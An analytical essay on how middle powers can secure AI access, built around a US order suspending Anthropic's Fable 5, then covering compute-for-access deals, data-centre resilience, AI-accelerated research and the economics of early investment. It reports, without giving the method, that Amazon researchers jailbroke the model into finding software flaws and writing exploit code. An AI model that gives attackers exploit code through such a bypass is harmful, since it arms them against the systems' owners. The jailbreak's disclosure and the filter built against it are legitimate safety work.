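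At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled the models for all customers. Its older models remained available.

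The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The first failure came at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived (Willison 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

The letter imposed a licence requirement without a public rule, as BIS had done by letter for Nvidia's chips. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one provision the department cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The order nevertheless covered citizens of Britain, France and Japan.

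#### The two sides' reasons

The government acted on a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

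Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, and that the flaws were minor, already known, and could also be found by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all releases of frontier models would stop. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which every model the company tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code.

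Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government has published no evidence against it. There was some independent reason for worry, however. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that, by the day of Fable 5's release, Britain's AI safety institute had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

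Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

#### Allied reactions and the return of the models

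Foreign customers had no part in this dispute. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau described the ban as a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support their own companies, such as the Paris-based developer Mistral.

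American organisations got access back first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes these partners as major US firms and government agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the other organisations in its security programme, including foreign ones.

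The model was more restricted when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests, which it passed to an older model. The company promised the government early access to powerful new models, reports on jailbreaks and computing capacity for testing. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had been to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that other companies faced similar scrutiny and that OpenAI had to show the government its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

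### Why models are easier to withdraw than chips

A country cut off from new chips can still run the ones it has, but customers who lost Fable 5 had nothing left to run, because the model's weights had never left Anthropic's control. They also could not have stockpiled its use. Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle powers should buy AI, gives this as the reason importers will always be vulnerable to sudden changes in supply.

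Having chips on their own territory would not have helped them. If Fable 5 had been running in a data centre near Paris, Anthropic would have had to switch it off there too. The order also applied by nationality, so it covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Lyon. Chip controls, by contrast, mostly depend on where a chip is going and which company will own or use it.

Models are harder to withhold selectively than chips. A seller can check where a shipment of chips is going. But the R Street Institute points out that a user may need only an email address and a form to open an account with a cloud model, and can disguise their location with cheap software. The government could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, so it had a reason to settle quickly. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

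Foreign customers may not have that protection next time. Lutnick's list of 26 June showed that the government could restore access to chosen organisations while everyone else waited. If developers learn to verify nationality reliably, an American president could block foreigners from using a model for months without inconveniencing American voters much.

The law is unsettled. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export law, and under its 2016 rules, potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. A company sued over the order on 23 June, arguing that answering a user's prompt isn't an export. The government's best reply is that foreign users could distil the model from its answers. But in a close parallel, BIS doesn't treat showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run as an export, even though someone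 can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The legal argument may not matter much in an emergency, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and no court had ruled by the time the government lifted the order.

The harm to most customers was modest, since they could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best public model, and lost only the capabilities it lacked. That loss might matter very little to a hospital that uses AI to summarise records, but a great deal to a bank trying to find its software flaws before attackers do. Switching also took some work. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to look for the models inside sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, especially those that adopt the newest model automatically.

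### Trading compute for access

Leicht divides an importer's risks into three levels. First, the seller may raise prices or offer a worse product, but being able to switch vendors is usually enough protection. Second, the seller may divert scarce compute to its own training runs or domestic customers, so the importer should have several suppliers in different places and perhaps some compute of its own. Third, the seller may cut the importer off. Leicht doesn't think a country can eliminate this risk without ruinous expense. He recommends secure national data centres for the most sensitive work and a fallback developer, such as Mistral, that European allies could share.

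He has also proposed compute-for-access, which he explained in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A country would help an American AI company build data centres on its territory, relieving the company's shortage of computing power for inference. In return, the company would guarantee the country market access to its models at least equal to what American commercial customers get.

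The deal would attract a company only if the country could build quickly. Leicht considers 18 to 24 months realistic for a large data centre and thinks that a gigawatt within one to two years could secure a deal. Building there would also spread the company's political risks, including local opposition to data centres in the United States. Nobody had yet signed such a contract when he gave the interview. The UAE had struggled to get permission to import chips at all and lacked the leverage to ask for more.

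Leicht favors signing with the company instead of the US government, because a government can always link access to some other dispute. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States stalled after American negotiators brought food standards into the talks. A company with billions invested abroad would have a reason to lobby Washington for the countries that host it.

#### Would it have worked in June 2026?

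Suppose Britain had already hosted a large data centre for Anthropic in return for equal access to Fable 5. Between 12 June and 1 July, American customers had no access to Fable 5, so British customers would have been entitled to none. The model then returned to both markets on the same day. Anthropic would have kept its promise throughout, but British hospitals would still have lost the model. Leicht accepts this but considers the episode irrelevant, because he designed the contract to prevent a lasting economic gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it.

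A contract that also covered Mythos 5 would have failed on 26 June, when selected American organisations regained access before foreign ones. Leicht expects computing capacity to matter less at this level. Allies would also have to meet American security standards, including checks on companies' ties to China. His interviewer mentioned a report in *Wired* that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration linked to China, access to Mythos.

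If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving Americans while cutting off the British, which the contract forbids. But honouring the contract would have meant breaking US law, and commercial contracts commonly excuse a company from obligations that a government order prevents it from meeting. Britain would have had to rely on Anthropic's influence in Washington.

That influence was weak in June. Anthropic was losing revenue from every customer and had filed for a stock market listing days earlier, so it already had reason to lobby as hard as it could. It still needed more than two weeks, and a change to the model, to get the order lifted. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had first raised the alarm. A hosting contract with one company would have added little influence. Contracts with several developers would have helped more,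 because OpenAI's models stayed available throughout.

Hosting compute in exchange for access to models therefore protects a host better against being passed over by a company than against a security order. If a company is short of computing and has to choose which markets get a new model first, a host with a signed contract is in a strong position. Hosts could also negotiate the right to keep running an older model on local machines if they lose access to the newest one, although an export order could cover the older model too.

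### A data centre after the supply stops

The compute a country keeps after a cut-off depends on who owns and operates its data centre. In a hypothetical case, a country has a 100-megawatt site with 50,000 Nvidia B200s, at two kilowatts per chip. The US government bans deliveries of chips, spare parts and software updates to the country, and forbids American companies to serve anyone there. In this example, the chips have no remote off switch, local power stays on and 5 percent of the chips fail each year.

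| Owner and operator | After a day | After a year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American owner and operator | Local users have no access | Still none, unless the state has seized the site and got it working | None, or a seized site with ageing chips |
| Local owner, American operator | Service stops when the operator withdraws | Much of it could be running under new local staff | Up to 41,000 ageing chips |
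| American owner, local operator | Open-weight models still run | About 47,500 chips, if local courts let the operator keep them | About 41,000 ageing chips, with ownership in dispute |
| Local owner and operator | Open-weight models still run | About 47,500 chips | About 41,000 ageing chips |

Closed American models stop working on the first day in every case. After that, the machines are useful only if the country has other models to run on them, so it should download good open-weight models in advance.

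On the first day, who operates the site matters most. The American operator holds the passwords and the software that assigns work to the machines. If the state owns the chips, it can hire engineers, erase the machines and start again, which might take weeks or months. If an American company owns them, the state must first seize them. A local company that takes over the chips could also end up on the Entity List, the American export blacklist.

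By the end of the first year, the local owner-operator has lost little of its computing capacity. Its remaining chips could still complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months at full speed, though several months is more realistic. But if world compute grows at its current rate, the site's share of it has fallen by more than 60 percent.

After four years, the same site would have about a fiftieth of its original share. It could still run hospital records systems, translate documents, and run newer open-weight models if they fit the old chips and software, but it could not train a frontier model. Even at a higher failure rate of 10 percent a year, about 33,000 chips would survive, so chip failures would matter less than the decline in share. Broken switches and cooling pumps might be a bigger problem, since one missing part can stop hundreds of working chips.

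Qatar's agreement combines two of these cases. If QAI runs its own 100,000 chips, Qatar could keep using them after a cut-off, but Qatari users could lose access to the 200,000 in American-operated data centres within hours. Buying chips and placing them abroad would be worse still, because a government that owned 50,000 chips in Texas would still own them after a cut-off but be unable to use them.

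## The argument for investing early

A government that fears being cut off from AI compute has a reason to build its own AI capacity, but it must still decide when. People who favour investing early give four reasons. AI helps to build better AI, so the leaders may pull further ahead every month. Reaching the frontier costs more the longer a country waits. Power, grid connections and skilled staff take years to secure. And a newcomer may soon lose access to the chips, models and people it would need.

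How much each reason matters depends on what the country wants. Compounding leads and rising prices matter to a state that wants to build frontier models. Long building times matter to any state that wants a large data centre, even if it will only use it to run open-weight models for ministries and hospitals.

### AI that helps build AI

If better models greatly speed up the research that produces the next ones, a country that enters the race in 2028 will start much further behind than one that enters today.

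The best measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

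The public evidence is mainly an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The main estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than others do.

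Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research AI performs. By Anthropic's count, its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff carried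 them out, and had a separate Claude model assign each a level of automation. Claude was therefore grading its own contribution, and small changes in how it judged "led" could change the total considerably. Still, so large a rise in six months is hard to explain by grading alone.

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling researchers' output, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each. Labour must then increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to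 nine times. She raises this to about ten because each new idea takes more work to find than the last.

Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. Her figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. Kwa (2026), also of METR, had earlier looked only at code volume. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

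The need for experiments is also the main objection to giving AI so much of the credit for the acceleration. When a lab's researchers produce more ideas, the lab has good reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this extra research compute is counted separately. His formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, a lab with the same staff and AI agents as Anthropic but a tenth of its research compute would progress at about 35 percent of Anthropic's rate. It would need 6.6 times the labour to match Anthropic's rate without more compute.

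If Tadepalli is right, leads still compound, but only for whoever has the chips. A country couldn't build such a lead by training more engineers or paying for a good coding agent.

#### What the evidence means for states

METR measured one company, which is the first to benefit from its own faster research. Whether other countries fall further behind depends on how fast their own labs can go. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader doubles its pace. If the follower continues at the old pace, after a year it will be 18 months behind, meaning it would need 18 months to reach the leader's position at that point. If it can buy the same AI help and also doubles its pace, it will be only three months behind, because it can cover the original six-month gap in half the time.

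The likely outcome is somewhere in between. Followers can buy coding agents, but the leaders keep their newest models private for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate of the company's AI R&D acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) A follower with access only to released models would see less of the leader's progress and get less help from it.

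No middle power has a lab close enough to the frontier to benefit from compounding as Anthropic does. A government that buys 50,000 chips this year to run other developers' models gets useful computing, but those chips don't produce better chips or models next year. Compounding is therefore a reason to own a frontier lab early, but only a weak reason to buy a modest amount of compute early.

Even for labs, the acceleration may not last. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

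### A $500 billion entry fee

Leicht's *The Moonshot*, written in June 2026 while Fable 5 was suspended, estimates that an allied project to give newcomers their own frontier lab would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on compute in 2026.

Leicht bases his estimate on the computing capacity that one major American lab has already scheduled. The project would need less capacity for customers, because it would have none at first, but perhaps more for research. He estimates that it would need about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. Chips and data centres would cost roughly $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, more than the big cloud companies pay, because an inexperienced builder would pay a premium in a tight market.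 Other costs bring his total to about $500 billion.

| Item | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power plants | 13 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies in member countries | 25 |
| Access to American coding agents for 18 months | 3 |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
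| Total | 486–511 |

The political payments are larger than the staff budget. They include subsidies to keep electricity affordable for industry, money for regions that host data centres, and dividends for people the project harms.

Leicht says his numbers "might be off by a lot" but expects them to have the right order of magnitude. Two of the smaller ones look odd, though neither changes the total much. He budgets about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at his own pay range of $5 million to $8 million a year, they would cost $3 billion to $4.8 billion over four years. The $3 billion he sets aside for electricity would pay for 5.5 gigawatts for only about one year at $60 per megawatt-hour.

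An error in the number of chips would matter far more. Three million B200s have about as much computing power as 6.8 million H100s, or nearly half of all the AI compute in the world at the start of 2026. But if the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year for four years, those B200s would provide little more than 1 percent of it. The project's share would be larger than that because it would buy newer chips in its later years. But Leicht took his target from what one lab had scheduled in mid-2026, and he expects American labs to add more. If the labs keep up their recent growth, 3 million chips may not be enough to reach the frontier in 2030.

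#### The price of delay

Leicht has also estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. At that rate, a project that cost $500 billion in June 2026 would cost $700 billion a year later. Some increase is plausible, because the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper. Newcomers also have to bid for chips and researchers against companies that are getting richer.

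The estimate is for keeping up with the best AI systems as they improve. The trend is the opposite for a state that would be satisfied with today's best capabilities, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance is falling.

Even for a state that wants a frontier lab, a rising price is a good reason to start now only if it is fairly sure it will go through with the project. Suppose a coalition can begin today for $500 billion, or wait a year and then pay $700 billion only if it still wants the lab. Waiting has the lower expected cost unless the chance that it will still want the lab is above 71 percent. This comparison leaves out the harm of getting the model a year later, which could be severe if frontier AI matters as much as Leicht fears.

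The $500 billion would also be only the first payment. Leicht expects a finished frontier model to be useful for about three months, after which the project would need a better one. American labs fund new models with sales to a huge market, which the project would lack. He suggests that the governments behind the project would have to be its first customers and might have to protect it from American competition at home. If it succeeded, they would own a valuable company, as European governments did with the aircraft maker Airbus, and could sell part of it.

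#### Why Leicht doubts it will happen

Leicht doesn't expect anyone to build the project. No middle power could pay for it or withstand American pressure alone. He considers the European Union, Canada and Australia the most likely founders, and thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably stay out because they rely on the United States for security. He proposes that governments irrevocably commit most of their money and facilities to stop Washington from buying members off one by one.

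He also sees little chance that finance ministries would put hundreds of billions into a technical bet with no clear business case. "In the real world, none of this will happen," he writes. He still prefers bargaining for access.

His case for the project also holds only if frontier AI gives its owners a decisive advantage and the United States cannot be relied on to share it. If either condition fails, importing models is much cheaper. In his view, a project that spent $200 billion and stopped short of the frontier would have failed at the only purpose that justified it. Governments that like the idea but object to the cost are therefore likely to pay for a cheaper version that does little good.

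### Waiting for power, buildings and people

A government can raise money in weeks, but getting a large data centre takes longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to estimate the cost of such delays. The model follows a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre for twelve years in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Its inputs include the cost of chips, construction, cooling and electricity, as well as taxes, the time needed to get power and the revenue from selling computing.

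In the American case, the data centre is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and each year of delay reduces that by about $550 million. By comparison, doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million, and a 20 percent tariff on servers would cost $172 million if the buyer bore 60 percent of it. Delay is so expensive because the site could earn nearly $200 million a month at the start, and because money already borrowed or spent on construction earns nothing until it opens.

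The loss is smaller than those monthly revenues suggest, because most of the income is delayed rather than lost. Receiving $10 billion one year late costs the same 5.5 percent if an investor discounts future income at just under 6 percent a year. That is enough to make a company choose Texas over Germany, but it is not disastrous for a country that opens its data centre a year late.

The estimated time to power varies widely. The table applies the estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues to a project approved in December 2026.

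| Country | Time to power | First chips running |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | October 2028 |
| United States | 24 months | December 2028 |
| Britain | 34 months | October 2029 |
| South Korea | 40 months | April 2030 |
| Germany | 42 months | June 2030 |

These estimates are rough medians from completed and announced projects, and individual sites differ widely. OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in 13 months, while the data-centre company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt site there. The estimates leave out early planning and land permits, so a government starting from nothing would wait longer. They also leave out the war in Iran. In the model, a long conflict that delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs would move the UAE from first place to sixth.

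The ranking measures what an investor would earn, which is different from what a country would gain. A data centre that rents every chip to an American lab can do very well in the model even if no local hospital or company uses it. The model also counts taxes as a cost, although the government receives them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves advise governments against spending scarce public money on such a profitable industry. They recommend speeding up permits and grid connections and using more on-site power.

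Long building times are therefore a better argument for preparing early than for buying chips early. Chips and servers, the most expensive part of a data center, usually arrive at the end of construction. A government can approve sites, strengthen the grid and reserve power now, then decide two years later which chips to buy and how many. The main risk is that operators may begin to reserve chips far in advance, and a country with a finished building could find that others had already bought the supply.

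#### Staff

Building a frontier lab also requires people who have worked in one. Leicht wants most of the project's engineers to come from American labs, because they would bring techniques those labs don't publish. He calls this "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". He expects this hiring to work less well over time, as labs divide their research into closed teams and AI agents take over work that people used to discuss.

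In his budget, a latecomer would pay seven founders a total of about $2.5 billion. Another 3,000 technical staff would cost around $40 billion over four years, or $3.3 million a person each year. Their pay would be this high partly because the project couldn't offer shares that might rise sharply in value. It would also pay recruits about $10 billion for the shares they gave up by leaving their previous employers.

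High pay may not be enough to build a good team. Meta paid top researchers sums like these, yet Leicht describes its new lab as troubled by internal conflict. Starting early gives a country more time to get the team right, but it could also mean paying a poor team for longer. Staff who know how to run data centres and adapt existing models are a safer early investment, because a country would need them whether it built its own models or imported them.

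#### Could the data centres open too late?

The faster AI improvement compounds, the less difference a new data centre can make, because data centres take so long to build. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Even if it takes until the end of 2028, a data centre approved today in Germany or South Korea would open more than a year after that.

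Leicht hopes for a frontier model within two years of launch, before most of the countries in the table could open a new data centre, so he sets aside $25 billion for rented computing. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus cluster, so $25 billion would rent a similar cluster for 20 months. Leicht also thinks governments could build faster in an emergency, and points out that Germany built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months in 2022.

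Investing now would help most if AI progress keeps speeding up for several years without reaching full self-improvement, because a lab that opened in 2029 would still have a chance to catch up. If self-improvement comes much sooner, only compute that already exists by then will matter. If progress slows down, countries have less reason to hurry.

### Buying before access closes

The last reason to invest early is that suppliers may stop selling. Malaysian companies that did not buy advanced chips before 19 November 2026 must now apply to the US government for a licence to buy them.

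A new lab could also lose access to American coding agents. Leicht reports that Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and he thinks competitors might do the same. The lab would have no good coding agent of its own at first, so losing the American ones would slow it down when it was furthest behind. He suggests that the project offer to run some of the agents on its own chips, which would give American companies a financial reason to supply them.

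But access also reopens, as it did for Fable 5 and for chips going to the UAE. A government that rushed to spend whenever access seemed about to close would now own a lot of ageing hardware.

An early start also doesn't protect a frontier project from being cut off while it is being built. The project would need American chips for four years, and each sign of success would give the United States more reason to refuse to supply them. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory from American companies. He hopes that Nvidia, which needs those supplies and wants more customers, would persuade Washington to keep selling. He admits that this is very risky, since it would use up bargaining power the members could have used to get access to American models.

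A smaller purchase is much less likely to provoke the United States. Fifty thousand chips for hospitals, government offices and network defence would not threaten any American lab, and a country could receive them all in one delivery. Because access may close, a country that already knows how it will use these chips has good reason to buy them early.

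## The argument for waiting

A government that doesn't yet know how it would use 50,000 chips has much less reason to buy them this year. Next year the same money will buy more computing power, and the same AI service will need less of it. The government will also know more about what AI can do and whether it still wants the project.

### How fast chips improve and age

Epoch AI estimates that the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, a government could match $1 billion of today's chips for about $670 million next year, and for about $300 million in three years. After four years, about $200 million of new chips could do the same work as the original $1 billion of chips, and would use less electricity.

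Improvement comes in jumps, as buyers move to a new generation of chips. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. The gain from waiting a year therefore depends heavily on the year. Epoch AI's figures use peak speeds and the price of the chip without its server. They also include Google's TPUs at what Google pays to have them made, which is probably less than an outside government would pay.

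Renting chips has not become cheaper in the same way. Rents for the H100, a 2022 chip, rose from October 2025 into the following spring, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers competed to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's spot market, and that older chips stay in demand because an H100 can still be the best value for training. By mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In late November prices moved in opposite directions, to $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

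These rents give a rough test of whether falling chip prices justify a delay. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so a year's improvement at the average rate would save a buyer about $8,600. Renting one around the clock for a year at $2.74 an hour costs about $24,000. A government that would keep its chips busy therefore loses much more by going without them than it saves by waiting. The loss equals the saving if the chips would be used about 36 percent of the time, or somewhat more after counting the owner's power and staff costs. If a ministry has no software or trained people ready, its chips could easily fall below that level in their first year, and it would do better to wait.

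### The same capability for less money

The cost of a given AI capability falls faster than the cost of chips, because developers also find ways to get the same result with less computing. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens (pieces of text) that each model needed to complete a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest market price. They estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall each year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition accounted for the rest.

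The estimate covers the best-value models at each date. Among all models, the factor by which costs fell each year was a little over half as large. The pace of decline also depended on how good a model the buyer needed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost of achieving a score in the top range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving one in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. A government whose work needs only a weak model therefore has less to gain by waiting.

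Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar rate of decline, five to ten times a year. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December a newer model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI warns that the decline could slow, since very small models may never handle long and varied tasks well. Developers often distil cheap models from better ones, and the distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

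Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the price of a single token falls more slowly. It halves every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, a fall of 47 and 36 percent a year, respectively. The price of a given capability can fall faster than the price of a token because the models in each class keep improving.

A government that buys chips now can still benefit from better software, because it can run next year's open-weight models on them. If better algorithms triple the work each chip can do, a health service with more patients to serve gets three times as much from the chips it owns. But a tax office with a fixed number of forms to process would need only a third of its chips, so it should have waited and bought fewer.

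### Fixed and moving targets

Whether waiting saves money depends on whether the government wants a particular capability or wants to keep up with the frontier. In the table's illustrative example, the cost of today's capability starts at $1 billion and falls by two-thirds each year, while the cost of reaching the frontier grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Date of purchase | Cost of today's capability | Cost of that year's frontier |
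|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| In one year | $333 million | $2.5 billion |
| In two years | $111 million | $6.25 billion |
| In three years | $37 million | $15.6 billion |

Waiting a year to buy today's capability saves $667 million, so the government should buy now only if a year's use is worth more than that. The savings shrink with each year of delay, and a second year saves only another $222 million. If the service is worth $300 million a year, the government should therefore wait one year and then buy.

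The illustrative fall to a third is slower than the fall Gundlach and colleagues measured, because a national project also pays for buildings and staff, which don't get cheaper. The illustrative growth rate for the frontier is also lower than the measured rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. Training compute grows fivefold a year, but cheaper chips offset part of the increase. Frontier models have also become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running them on benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason more before they answer.

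In the table, a country that waits a year to reach the frontier pays $2.5 billion instead of $1 billion. But a country that reaches it today also has to spend more to be there next year. If nothing it bought is still useful, it pays another $2.5 billion, for a total of $3.5 billion. If everything is still useful, it pays another $1.5 billion, for a total of $2.5 billion, the same as the country that waited. In this example, starting early therefore doesn't lower the total cost of being at the frontier next year. It gives the country an extra year there, and perhaps experience that it couldn't buy later. The same reasoning applies to Leicht's estimate of how much delay would add to the cost of an allied laboratory.

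For many public uses of AI, the performance a government needs doesn't depend on how good other people's models are. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records needs a model that does this reliably, and its summaries don't get worse when someone else gets a better model. When the government is competing with someone, the performance it needs rises as its rival's models improve. A network defence that was good enough last year may fail against attackers with this year's model. A ministry that wants AI for both purposes could sensibly postpone the hospital system and pay for the network defence now.

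### Why an unmade choice has value

These comparisons assume that the government knows what the capability will be worth. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under uncertainty*, explain why a government that doesn't know this should often wait. Their theory applies to investments that are hard to reverse and can be postponed, when conditions keep changing. The option value of waiting is what an investor gains by keeping the choice to invest open.

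Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion, and its benefits over its lifetime will be worth either $1.6 billion or $600 million, with equal probability. The average is $1.1 billion, so building passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the government will learn next year which case it is in, it can wait and build only in the good one. Waiting then gains it $600 million half of the time, or $300 million on average, compared with $100 million from building now. Waiting is better as long as the lost year of service is worth less than the $200 million difference. Pindyck describes investing as "killing" the option to wait, which makes the value of that option part of the project's cost. Here the option is worth $300 million, so the full cost of building now is $1.3 billion, more than the expected benefit.

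The value of waiting can greatly raise the benefits needed to justify investing. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that with reasonable assumptions an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. In the simplest version of the theory, the required multiple is β/(β − 1), where β is the positive solution of ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0, r is the discount rate, μ is the expected growth of the benefits and σ is their volatility. With a discount rate of 10 percent and growth of 2.5 percent, the benefits must be 1.9 times the cost if volatility is 20 percent, and 2.9 times if it is 40 percent.

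The formula works only if the benefits grow more slowly than the discount rate. If the value of AI grew by 50 percent a year indefinitely, a planner who followed the formula would keep waiting and never buy anything. The theory is more useful for finding which parts of a project are hard to undo.

Buying chips is easier to reverse than it looks while even old ones rent for high prices, because a government that changed its mind could rent them to others, though it might need American permission. A building designed for AI chips is harder to use for anything else, but it can house several generations of them. Software written around one company's model may have no resale value.

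### Deploy, pilot or wait

A government can also try AI on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares small trials with waiting and with full deployment. Its model is about companies and applies to states only by analogy, and Tewari offers its numbers as illustrations, not estimates. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software.

The model has two dates. An organisation with capability *k*, using AI of quality *m*, gains *A* × *k* × *m* in each period, where *A* is the importance of the task. Full deployment costs *I*, which the organisation cannot recover. At the second date the best AI has quality *M*, which is unknown in advance and has mean μ. Gains at the second date count for δ times as much as gains today.

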